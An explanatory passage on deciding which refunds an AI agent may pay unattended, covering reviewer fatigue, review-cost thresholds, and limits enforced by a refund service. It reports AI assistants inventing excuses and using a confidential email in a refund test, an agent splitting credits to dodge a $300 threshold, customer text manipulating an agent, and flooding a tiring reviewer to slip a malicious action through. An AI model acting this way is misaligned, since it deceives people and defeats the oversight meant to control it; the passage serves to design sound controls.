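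The agents' code may have improved, since their makers released updates during 2025. A reviewer who finds less to fix will approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation, because a reviewer whose trust was justified would go on inspecting just as closely. But reviewers usually comment when they find something to say, so better code would reduce the number of comments even if they still read every line. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and accept that they can't rule this explanation out.

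Reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers on the same projects approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of changes written by people. By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. This shift towards favouring the agents' work is consistent with the agents having improved, but also with reviewers having got used to them.

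The median time between a change's arrival and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had a growing backlog and were leaving the routine changes until last, though the records can't show how long anyone spent reading.

Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be writing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations and found that human comments per thousand lines of code declined for all types of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI. The paper treats this as a hint that reviewers are paying less attention. The measure would also fall if the changes grew longer without giving reviewers more to discuss, and AI may have been used in some of the pull requests where none was detected.

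Less attention from reviewers matters to a business only if more mistakes get through. On this point, some evidence supports the manager who wants fewer reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

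The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The company filled the gap with AI review tools, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

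Even so, the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The share that the company accepted stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues caution that acceptance is a weak measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and that a count of undone changes misses hidden defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The AI review tools may also have caught some of the errors that people no longer looked for. Still, the company cut back its human review considerably without a sudden drop in quality, which is more than many advocates of human review would have predicted. The retailer has less reason to be reassured. Bad software often breaks and an engineer has to fix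 it, but a wrong refund can go unnoticed because the customer is satisfied and the case is closed.

### More signatures on the same payment

If one reviewer misses too much, a firm can add another, but reviewers who have the same training and look at the same screen often miss the same errors. If each reviewer independently missed half of the wrong refunds, two in a row would let through a quarter of them, and three would let through an eighth. More get through when the reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

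In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it paid off the entire $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). Three people had approved the payment. A district court later found that one had entered it, another had checked it and a senior manager had given the final approval. All three believed that their settings in the payment software would keep the principal inside the bank.

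The three approvers shared a mistaken belief about the software, much as Michigan's investigators used the same averaging rule as their computer. That belief is enough to explain their mistake without assuming they were tired, and more time might not have helped. The payment was supposed to get two independent checks after the first employee entered it, but both checkers held the same belief as that employee.

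Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021 a court ruled for the lenders who had refused, and an appeals court didn't vacate that judgment until September 2022. A retailer won't spend two years in court to recover a mistaken $60 refund, so it should treat that money as lost.

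Reviewers can also keep signing off on requests they no longer read. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could review the retailer's 5,000 refunds in 100 minutes.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm flagged claims for tests and procedures that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed off on rejecting these claims in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

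Cigna called the suggestion that its doctors rejected claims without examining them "incorrect", and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Cigna also argued that the system gives doctors time for more complex reviews. Asked about that argument in an interview carried by OPB, ProPublica reporter Maya Miller agreed that the system approves some claims automatically, but said the investigation was about the ones it denied.

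According to the former employees, Cigna designed the process so that its doctors didn't need to read what they signed. The doctors hadn't started out reading carefully and then worn down. Former executives told ProPublica that handling a denial in the normal way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay the smaller claims until batch signatures made them cheap to refuse.

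For the retailer, too, reviewing every refund would cost more than the errors do. If it still requires a human signature for each one, its managers will have a strong incentive to make signing quicker, and the easiest way is to let people approve fifty refunds with one click.

Quick refusals are also unlikely to draw complaints. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial from this system. One patient who appealed, a physician, had to take his case over a $350 blood test to an outside reviewer, who ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

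### When reviewing less catches more

If a reviewer's attention runs out during a shift, each routine case she reads leaves her with less for the next one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect. In the simulation, an automated guard scores the risk of each of 125 actions by a coding agent, sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer and lets the rest go ahead. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never sends it to the reviewer or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it.

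The reviewer in the simulation is a formula:

**chance of stopping a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2**

A reviewer's capacity is the number of reviews she can do before her attention starts to slip. With a capacity of 25, she stops every dangerous action through her 25th review, but the share she stops falls to half by her 50th and to one in five from the 65th onward. Turan tried different thresholds for the guard and recorded how much danger got through.

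| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to her at the safest setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through when she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending the reviewer every action was more dangerous than sending her about two-thirds of them. A reviewer with more capacity could usefully handle a larger share.

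No human reviewers took part in the simulation. Turan chose the fatigue formula and says the result follows directly from it. The formula is also generous, because the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers began by stopping about 17% of dangerous commands. Two-thirds of the 125 actions should have gone to a person or never run, compared with one refund in 50 at the retailer. Turan chose difficult actions and supplied the correct answers, which are debatable. An AI model judging the same actions labelled 45 safe in the role of a cautious reviewer and 87 safe in the role of a pragmatic one.

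Turan limits the argument to decisions that depend on judgment and whose consequences take time to appear. When the correct answer eventually becomes known, as it does with bank fraud, Turan would check the person and the machine against it and use whichever does better. Refunds fall in between because the retailer can easily establish later whether an order was inside the 30-day window, but may never know whether the shoes arrived damaged.

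The result also depends on whether the guard can tell which actions are risky. Suppose the retailer's ten reviewers follow Turan's formula with a capacity of 50. If each reads 105 refunds chosen at random, the team stops about 15 of the day's 100 wrong ones. If each clicks through 500, the team stops about 31, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five. The formula ignores how long a reviewer spends on each case, so it overstates how many wrong refunds a rushing team would stop. But it shows that reading fewer refunds doesn't help if the retailer picks them at random. If the retailer could choose 1,050 refunds that included 60 of the 100 wrong ones, the same ten reviewers would stop about 44.

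## Deciding which actions still need approval

Reviewers catch more problems when someone picks the right refunds for them to read. A firm that has always reviewed everything has rarely had to pick, so it may not know what each review was for.

### Listing the checkpoints

The retailer first lists every point at which a refund now waits for somebody. For each one, it records the harm the checkpoint addresses, how often it changed the outcome, what its delay contributed, and what could do the same job once an agent handles the refunds. The supervisor's approval gets three rows because it does several jobs that need different replacements. The percentages, like the retailer's other figures, are invented.

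| Checkpoint | Harm it addresses | How often it changed the outcome | What the delay contributed | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk compares the request with the order and policy | Refunds the policy doesn't allow | 8% of requests | Very little | The agent's decision, with software checking dates and amounts |
| Supervisor approves each refund | Clerks' mistakes | 1% of proposals | Hours in which new facts could arrive | Human review of selected refunds |
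| The same approval | Theft by staff | No cases on record | Time to notice the same card twice | Separate people to write the agent's instructions and approve its refunds |
| The same approval | Large totals paid before anyone notices | Nobody counted | A cap of 15 refunds an hour per supervisor | A limit on money refunded per hour |
| Finance manager approves refunds over $500 | Large single losses | 4% of those she saw | About a day, often enough for the goods to come back | None: keep the approval |
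| Supervisor phones customers who want the money on a different card | A thief using a customer's account | 10% of calls | Time for the real customer to notice | None: keep the call |

The percentages should come from the refund system's logs and include reduced amounts and requests for more evidence as well as refusals. The logs will still miss some changes. When a supervisor tells a clerk to look at an order again before he has entered anything, she changes the outcome, but the system has no record of it. Someone should spend a morning beside her and ask what she looks at that isn't on the screen.

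Some changes also make things worse. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a framework for judging software that reads invoices and bank statements. It separates four results of human review: the reviewer corrects a machine's error, accepts the error, changes something that was already right, or passes on a case she can't settle. If half of the supervisor's changes were false blocks, she caught half as many errors as one would infer from the 1%.

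### What a low rejection rate can hide

A manager who sees that the supervisor changes only one refund in 100 may conclude that her approval is nearly useless. But the share of refunds she rejects depends on how many are wrong and how many of those she notices. Leaving false blocks aside:

**rejection rate = error rate × catch rate**

If she rejects 1% of refunds, the log doesn't show how many were wrong or what share of those she caught. She would reject 1% if 1% were wrong and she caught them all, if 2% were wrong and she caught half, or if 7.4% were wrong and she caught 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands.

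To tell them apart, someone has to recheck refunds that the supervisor approved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends working out the right answers to past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal load. Suppose the supervisor correctly rejected 10 proposals out of 1,000, and an experienced colleague then rechecks the other 990 without hurrying. If he finds 10 more wrong refunds, the error rate is 2% and the supervisor's catch rate is 50%. If he finds 64, the error rate is 7.4% and her catch rate is about 14%.

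Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers reject less when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. A falling rejection rate can therefore result from weaker review, even when applications haven't improved.

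A checkpoint that never rejects anything may still deter theft, because the false refunds that clerks decide not to enter don't appear in any log. Once an agent prepares the refunds, clerks can no longer enter false ones, but anyone who can edit the agent's instructions has a bigger opportunity to steal. Customers may also submit more false claims once they learn that no person reads them.

Deterrence is hard to measure even with an experiment. If the retailer removed the approval from a random tenth of refunds, customers wouldn't know which refunds still needed it, so they would behave the same way in both groups. To measure deterrence, the retailer would have to remove the approval openly, perhaps in one country, and wait for customers to find out.

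### Three groups of actions

With the list finished, the retailer sorts the agent's possible actions into those it may complete unattended, those that wait for a person's approval, and those the system refuses. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes software that first applies the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow them, and sends whatever is left to a person. The order matters because nobody will think of every kind of refund in advance, and an unforeseen one would be paid automatically if the software allowed whatever was left.

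*Set up two-party approvals*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, describes a similar choice. A merchant can require approval for an action or block it, depending on the amount, who is asking, or how many requests have arrived within a set time. By default, every refund requested with an "agent-tagged" key, a credential that marks the software as an AI agent, needs approval. The merchant can loosen or delete that rule. A request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days, so if a merchant neglects the queue, customers won't get their refunds even though nobody rejected them.

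Stripe's rules don't let anyone approve their own request, but a business with one employee can still apply them to an agent because Stripe counts the agent as separate from the owner. This gives very small firms a second party to the approval process, though the owner still has to read the requests.

Few actions should be refused outright. The retailer would refuse any refund larger than the customer paid, a second refund for the same item, and any attempt by the agent to raise its own limits. A reviewer could reject these, but she might approve one out of habit, and the retailer would lose almost nothing by forbidding them. In the rare case where a customer is owed more than the purchase price, an employee can make the payment by hand. Anthropic treats some commands in Claude Code this way. It designed the automated checker never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside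 destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

### What makes one refund riskier than another

The amount is the easiest variable to use because every refund has one, and a threshold on it limits what a single mistake can cost. It works better alongside a few other variables.

One factor is whether the retailer can get the money back. If the agent wrongly issues $400 in store credit, the retailer can cancel whatever the customer hasn't spent. If the agent sends the $400 to a card instead, the retailer probably can't recover it. Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility and potential damage, which separates these two refunds even though the amounts are equal.

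The decision also depends on whether the retailer knows the customer and where the money is going. An account opened yesterday has no history to compare with the claim. Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, which sells invoice-processing software, told PYMNTS that routine supplier payments can go through automatically, while unusual locations and large amounts can still warrant human review. Most new customers are honest, so a new account is a reason to review a claim but a poor reason to refuse it.

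Evidence can also conflict. The photograph may show a different pair of shoes, or the customer may give one reason on Monday and another on Wednesday. Retailers may see stories change more often as customers hand their complaints to AI assistants. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a test by Vals AI in which six assistants tried to recover a train fare after the 28-day claim deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the passenger couldn't complete her bank's identity checks, first that she was overseas and later that she had poor phone reception. Fable 5.1 wrongly blamed the late claim on her mother's illness, which it had learned about from a confidential email.

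Vals AI ran each model once and told it to try everything possible, so the test can't show how often assistants behave this way. But a refund agent that reads only the latest message might find each of those excuses reasonable, so it needs to compare them.

The last variable is the effect on the customer. A wrong refusal hurts the customer, and so can bad information. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterward, which was not the airline's policy. According to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*, a Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline could not separate itself from the chatbot. The retailer should therefore decide which refusals need approval, as well as which payments do. It could let the agent refuse a claim but send the case to a person if the customer objects.

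The amount alone is a poor guide to which refunds need approval. Suppose a customer returns a $400 jacket, the warehouse scans it in, and the refund will go to the original card. Perhaps one such refund in 1,000 is wrong, for an expected loss of 40 cents. Another customer, with a day-old account, claims $45 for damaged shoes and sends a photograph that appeared in an earlier claim. If three in ten of those claims are false, the expected loss is $13.50. A rule that sends every refund over $300 to a person would have an employee check the jacket refund while the agent paid the shoe claim without review. Customers can also learn the limit and ask for $299, which is one reason the retailer needs cumulative limits too.

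### When a review pays for itself

These variables can be combined in a short calculation. If the agent pays without a review, the expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss the retailer can't recover. If a person reviews the refund, the retailer pays for the review and still loses money on the errors she misses:

**expected cost with review = cost of review + probability of error × unrecoverable loss × (1 − catch rate)**

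Review pays when this comes to less than the expected loss without it. Subtracting the part that appears on both sides leaves:

**probability of error × unrecoverable loss × catch rate > cost of review**

Lonkar derives an equivalent rule for financial documents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), on combining probability estimates, uses a simpler and much older standard rule, under which a check is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of checking divided by the loss the check would prevent. If the chance of a fault is 30%, a check is worthwhile at 20% of the loss but not at 40%. This rule has no catch rate because it assumes that the check always works.

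The retailer calculates the smallest loss worth reviewing by dividing the cost of a review by the chance that it catches an error. A review costs $3, the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and reviewers catch half of those errors, so the threshold is $3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or $300. Other assumptions give very different thresholds.

| Probability that the refund is wrong | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% |
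|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about $4,400 | $1,200 | about $670 |
| 2% | about $1,100 | $300 | about $170 |
| 20% | about $110 | $30 | about $17 |

The average refund is $60, well below $300. Reviewing a refund of that size would save 60 cents on average and cost $3. The review becomes worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 10%, assuming the reviewer still catches half of the errors.

Oddly, the left-hand column implies that the worse the reviewers are, the less the retailer should ask them to review. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it should send them only actions with potential losses above about $1,100. It would do better to find out why they miss so much. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests a method for deploying agents in businesses, repeats its calculations with assumed success rates for human review from 80% to 100%. The assumed rate, more than the agent's ability, determined how much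 of the range of reliability targets could be met.

Setting the threshold slightly wrong does little harm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers a task in which a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 600 minutes, so checking saved time on average when the error rate exceeded 4.5%. At 5%, skipping the check lost an expected 30 minutes, three more than the check took. Similarly, the retailer loses an expected 20 cents if it doesn't review a $320 refund. Whether the probability of an error is 2% or 20% matters much more.

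The retailer has to estimate that probability by checking groups of similar past refunds. If it examines 500 claims from new accounts with doubtful photographs and finds that 100 should not have been paid, it can use 20% for similar claims. It can use the agent's own confidence estimates only after comparing them with checked results.

The agent may still make errors even if a check finds none, a point Lonkar makes formally. If none of 100 randomly chosen refunds is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the usual 95% confidence limit), which gives a threshold of about $200. If 1,000 are checked without an error, the limit falls to about 0.3% and the threshold rises to about $2,000. The retailer therefore needs to check many refunds before it can justify leaving the large ones to the agent.

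Grouping is worthwhile because errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose that 250 of the day's 5,000 refunds show a warning sign, such as a new account with conflicting evidence, and that 20% of those are wrong. This group then contains 50 of the day's 100 errors. If the errors average $60 and reviewers catch half of them, reviewing the group costs $750 and saves $1,500, while reviewing every refund costs five times what it saves. But if reviewers catch only 13.6% of the errors, reviewing even this group loses money, because it saves only about $410.

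### What the formula leaves out

The calculation leaves out the deterrent effect of reviews and any legal duties to involve a person, which apply whether or not a review saves money. It also includes only the retailer's gains and losses, so it omits the harm to a customer who waits two days for a review or wrongly gets nothing.

Lonkar notes that reviewers can also introduce errors, and the retailer can include the cost of these if it has the figures. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of correct refunds, and each mistake costs $20 in extra correspondence and lost goodwill, the average cost of a review rises by about 20 cents and the threshold rises from $300 to about $320.

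Rare large losses are a bigger problem. The formula uses an average probability for separate errors, but the customer with the persuasive wording raised the probability for every refund that night. Limiting total refunds would cost the retailer less than raising its assumed error rate to allow for such nights, which would mean paying people to read thousands of ordinary refunds.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers one way to include errors that spread. Its model assumes that each unreviewed action becomes more harmful as the unreviewed share grows, because agents build on one another's mistakes. A number called β sets the strength of this effect. When a review costs more than the harm from one isolated action, the best share to leave unattended is:

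**(cost of review − harm per action) ÷ (2 × β × harm per action)**

If the answer is above 1, the agent can do everything unattended. The retailer's expected harm is $1.20 per refund, 2% of $60. If β is 1, meaning that the harm per refund doubles when nobody reviews any refunds, the best unattended share is ($3 − $1.20) ÷ (2 × $1.20), or 75%. People would then review a quarter of refunds, even though no single review saves as much as it costs.

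This model assumes that reviewers catch every error, and the retailer hasn't measured β. It also treats all actions as equally risky, so the retailer can't use it to choose which quarter of them to review. The model supports reviewing refunds only if an error in one can lead to errors in others, perhaps because the agent consults its earlier decisions as precedents. If each refund is independent, β is close to zero and the model leaves all of them unreviewed.

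The retailer can allow for some of these omissions by setting its limits on the cautious side. Once people review the 250 suspicious refunds, the error rate among the rest falls to about 1%, which would justify a threshold of about $570. The retailer keeps $300 anyway. Its starting rules are:

| Group | Actions |
|---|---|
| Unattended | Refunds of up to $300 with no warning sign, and up to $30 with one |
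| Waiting for approval | Refunds over $300, refunds over $30 with a warning sign, refunds to a different card, and refusals the customer disputes |
| Refused | Refunds larger than the customer paid, second refunds for the same item, and changes to the agent's own limits |

If an action fits more than one group, the stricter rule applies. The finance manager still approves refunds over $500.

### Fitting the rules to the reviewers

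These rules must send reviewers no more cases than they have time to read. Suppose 100 ordinary refunds a day exceed $300, in addition to the 250 with a warning sign. At four minutes each, the 350 reviews take 23 hours and 20 minutes. Four reviewers have 28 hours between them, which leaves some time for a busy morning and the occasional disputed refusal.

With only two reviewers, the retailer could review 210 cases a day and would have to rank the refunds by how much a review is likely to save. Reviewing a $60 refund with a warning sign would save an expected $6, while reviewing an ordinary $400 refund, with a 1% chance of being wrong, would save $2. The reviewers should therefore read the $60 refund first, even though ranking by size would put the $400 one first.

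While the team is full, reviewing one case means giving up another that would have saved about $6. The reviewer's time therefore costs $6 instead of $3, which doubles every threshold in the earlier table. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of office work. As the queue grows, each minute of checking delays everyone waiting, so a sensible reviewer examines only the riskier cases and spends less time even on those.

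Their result is theoretical, but it will be familiar to anyone who has worked through a queue of cases. The threshold will rise when reviewers are busy, whether or not the retailer has a policy about it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes limiting how many cases each reviewer receives in a given period at each level of risk. The retailer should also decide beforehand whether cases over that limit wait until the next day or go through without review. In this example, it should probably hire a third reviewer, since each additional suspicious refund costs $3 to review and saves $6.

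Sending people too many actions to review also helps attackers, who can hide a malicious action among harmless ones. Turan tested this with the simulated tiring reviewer. When the guard sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A customer could try the same thing on a refund desk by filing dozens of trivial claims before a large false one.

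People may also need to review some ordinary cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for humans, partly to maintain the skills they need to oversee the rest. If the retailer picks these cases at random from the refunds the agent would otherwise handle without approval, it also learns how often the agent gets ordinary refunds wrong.

### How far executives would go

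PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* interviews executives at Paymentology, Tungsten Automation, Maverick Payments and i2c who already favour this kind of sorting. They expect software to take over routine approvals while employees keep the decisions that require explaining, making an exception or accepting an unusual risk. They also want evidence that a system can handle a decision before they delegate it, and they accept that the company remains responsible for the result.

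Maverick's Justin Downey described a working version in PYMNTS's *Faster Payments Now Depend on Smarter Compliance*. Maverick automatically accepts new customers with low-risk profiles, and specialists review the higher-risk ones. These companies sell payment and invoicing technology, so they have an interest in customers automating more. Their examples also come from supplier payments, account decisions and sign-ups, where the firm may know more about the other party than a shop knows about a customer with damaged shoes.

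Bret Taylor, who runs the AI agent company Sierra and chairs OpenAI, said at a conference in February 2025 that a business using an agent must accept that the agent will sometimes do something the business disagrees with. Removing all of the agent's discretion, he said, would defeat the purpose of having one. Accepting that risk is reasonable for a $60 refund, but it would be alarming for payroll.

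*How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026) is a panel report from Nacha, which governs the US network for bank-to-bank payments. In it, Jagdeep Sahota, founder of Luminary Advisors, said he would not yet let a model decide on its own to move money. He gave payroll as one example of where people should stay involved, because a single delayed payroll or misdirected payment could damage a company's reputation and share price. Chetan Cariappa of Intellect Design Arena, which sells banking software, agreed that AI should complement people rather than replace them.

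Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet sells AI agents to businesses, takes a similar view of shopping. He told CBS News, for *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, that he likes to control where his own money goes and that Tasklet doesn't recommend using its agents to shop. His caution is somewhat more credible because it goes against his commercial interest, but a shopper choosing what to buy faces different risks from a retailer refunding an order it can look up.

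None of these people was talking about small retail refunds. Sahota's position would require a person to approve every one, which is also Stripe's default for agents. This is sensible at first, when the retailer doesn't know how often its agent is wrong, but it is harder to defend after several thousand checked refunds. Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the loss each side has in mind. A threshold can accommodate both, since a company's payroll would exceed any figure in the table above and still need approval.

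Companies seem to publish very little about the refund limits they use. Stripe lets each merchant choose an amount and doesn't suggest one. A developer building a support agent for Shopify stores asked on the company's forum about allowing unattended refunds of up to about $200 or the value of the order (*What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*). This was a proposal, with no results to support it. With the retailer's $3 reviews and 50% catch rate, a $200 limit would make sense for an agent that got about 3% of its refunds wrong.

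## Enforcing limits in the payment system

The retailer has decided that its agent may pay refunds of up to $300 without human approval when nothing looks suspicious. The easiest place to put that rule is in the agent's instructions, as a sentence forbidding larger refunds without approval. The model will usually follow it, but the customer's messages are also part of the model's input. If a customer writes that a supervisor has already approved $900, that claim can affect the model's decision, so the instruction alone can't guarantee the limit.

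A hard limit is one that the system executing the action enforces and the agent cannot override. If the payment system rejects every refund over $300 that has no approval attached, a customer who persuades the agent to issue a larger one still won't receive it without approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) takes this approach to manipulated agents generally. The design restricts what the agent has authority to do instead of trying to detect manipulative text, so even a manipulated agent can't take an action outside its authority.

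This works only if the agent has no other way to move the money. The agent shouldn't hold the retailer's password for the payment processor, the company that sends money back to customers' cards. Instead, it sends a request to a small, ordinary program, here called the refund service, which holds the password and decides whether to use it. Bhadane and colleagues arrange their system the same way.

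In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) tried 10,000 times to bypass a similar gate by calling a tool directly, and every attempt failed. However, Fatmi's own company makes the software, and the tests ran on one computer. The paper also reports that 0.07% of attempts in normal operation fell outside the gate's coverage. By the paper's definition, this means that actions ran without valid permission. Fatmi blames faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. At the same rate, a retailer processing 5,000 refunds a day would issue three or four without valid permission, so it should ask for a fuller explanation before buying the software.

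### One refund call, step by step

In the case of the damaged $60 shoes, the agent reads the customer's message, decides she qualifies, and sends the refund service a request containing the claim number, order, item, amount and card to refund. The service looks up everything else itself. If the agent adds a note that the warehouse has received the shoes, the service ignores the note and checks the warehouse's records.

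It then makes five checks.

| Check | Where the service looks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| This customer placed the order | Order records | Deny |
| Total refunds, including this one, don't exceed what she paid | Payment records | Deny |
| The return window is open | Courier's delivery date | Hold for approval |
| Nobody has already refunded this item | Refund, credit and dispute records | Deny |
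| The money will go to the original payment method | Payment records | Hold for approval |

The refund for the shoes passes all five checks. It is also below the retailer's threshold and has no warning signs, so the service allows it and tells the processor to pay. A $400 refund that passed the same checks would wait for a reviewer. A late claim also goes to a person, because the agent should have refused it and someone should find out why it didn't. The checks add almost no delay. In Fatmi's test, half of the decisions took about 2 milliseconds or less, and 95% took less than 10.

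Programming the return window has the useful side effect of settling when the 30 days begin. The written policy left this out, so a programmer has to choose a date and someone at the retailer has to agree to it.

The processor enforces some limits itself. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant can make several refunds against one charge but can't return more than the original amount, and the money can go only to the original payment method. But these limits don't account for the retailer's return policy or any store credit it has already given the customer. If a reviewer agrees to pay a customer on a different card, the retailer will have to send the money another way, perhaps by bank transfer, and the refund service needs to control those payments too.

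A check can also fail because a database doesn't respond. If the service tries to look up whether anyone has refunded the shoes and gets an error, careless software may treat the error as a "no" and pay. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which proposes a method for specifying what agents must do, distinguishes a failed search from a successful one that finds nothing. After a failed search, the agent may only hold off or pass the case to a person. A successful search that finds nothing is reliable only if the records are complete. If the retailer's branches record store credits in a separate system, an empty result from the website's database doesn't rule out that a branch has already given the customer credit for the shoes.

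Song's paper illustrates the method without a controlled test, but the rule takes little effort to follow. If the refund database fails for half an hour, about 104 refunds wait. Most don't need a reviewer, because the service can repeat the checks once the database is back.

### Warnings that anyone can dismiss

The refund service has no outcome in which it warns the agent and lets it continue. A trading error at Citigroup shows why.

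On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London trading arm, meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the bank's UK regulators, the trader dismissed a pop-up alert that listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* quotes the FCA's criticism that the alert's design let the trader override it without scrolling down to read the rest.

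Hard limits did much better. The FCA found that the bank's controls stopped $255 billion of the order, including $248 billion stopped by two hard blocks. But no block applied to the order as a whole, so the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell in portions over the rest of the day. This gave the trader time to cancel after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the other regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

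An AI agent would probably read all 711 warnings, unlike the trader, but it could still dismiss them effortlessly and carry on. A warning is useful when the person who sees it has time to think and some reason to stop. The payment system should refuse any action the retailer never wants.

### The same refund sent twice

The refund service allows the $60 payment and sends it to the processor. The processor pays, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent sees only that the call timed out, so it tries again, as a sensible employee might, and the processor pays another $60.

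If the shoes were the whole order, Stripe would reject the second refund because the total refunded would exceed the original charge. If they were part of a $180 order, both refunds would fit within the limit, and the customer would receive $120. Checking the retailer's own records may not prevent this, because the service might not record a refund until it receives confirmation.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that makes a repeated request count only once. The service attaches a label such as "claim 4471" to the first request and reuses it for every retry. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result when the key appears again. The customer therefore gets the $60 only once, however many times the service retries. If a retry has the same key but a different amount, Stripe returns an error.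 *API idempotency*, from the processor Adyen, likewise says that a merchant can safely retry after a timeout by sending the same key.

The protection fails if each attempt gets a new key. Stripe's software can create keys automatically for its own retries, but an AI agent that tries again makes a separate call, which may look like a new refund. For such retries, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells merchants to create a key for the operation, save it, and supply it with every attempt. The refund service should therefore build the key from the claim number, without input from the agent, before it first contacts the processor.

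Keys also expire. In the older version of its interface, Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which the same key can start a second refund. Stripe advises services to stop retrying after 24 hours and look up what happened. The service may need to do that sooner if Stripe reports an internal error, because the refund might have gone through anyway and repeating the request will only return the saved error.

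Fatmi's gate removes duplicate requests before they reach a payment processor. In a test with a million copies of one request, sent by 64 processes at once, it never executed the action twice. But it recognises duplicates by their content, and two legitimate refunds can have the same content. For example, a customer who bought two pairs of the same $60 shoes and received both damaged is owed two $60 refunds. Each request has to identify the pair as well as the price, or the gate will treat the second refund as a duplicate.

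### Five payments of $90

The agent can avoid the $300 approval threshold by giving a customer five $90 credits instead of one $450 credit. It can do this without intending to evade the limit, because the customer is unhappy and the system blocks the large payment but allows small ones. The customer can also split the payment herself by filing five claims.

To prevent this, the refund service keeps running totals and compares each request with the total so far. The retailer uses three:

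| Total | What it includes | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | Refunds, credits and other compensation | What the customer paid | Deny |
| Per customer, over 30 days | The same, except for goods the warehouse has received back | $300 | Hold for approval |
| Per day, all customers | Everything the agent gives away unattended | $360,000 | Hold for approval |

The customer total lets three of the $90 credits through. The fourth would bring the total to $360, so it waits for a reviewer, and the retailer has paid $270 instead of $450. Leaving returned goods out of the total avoids penalising people who order several sizes and send most of them back. A customer can get around the limit by opening new accounts, so the service should also count by card and delivery address. That will sometimes combine the refunds of two honest people in one household, which is a good reason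 to hold their refunds rather than deny them.

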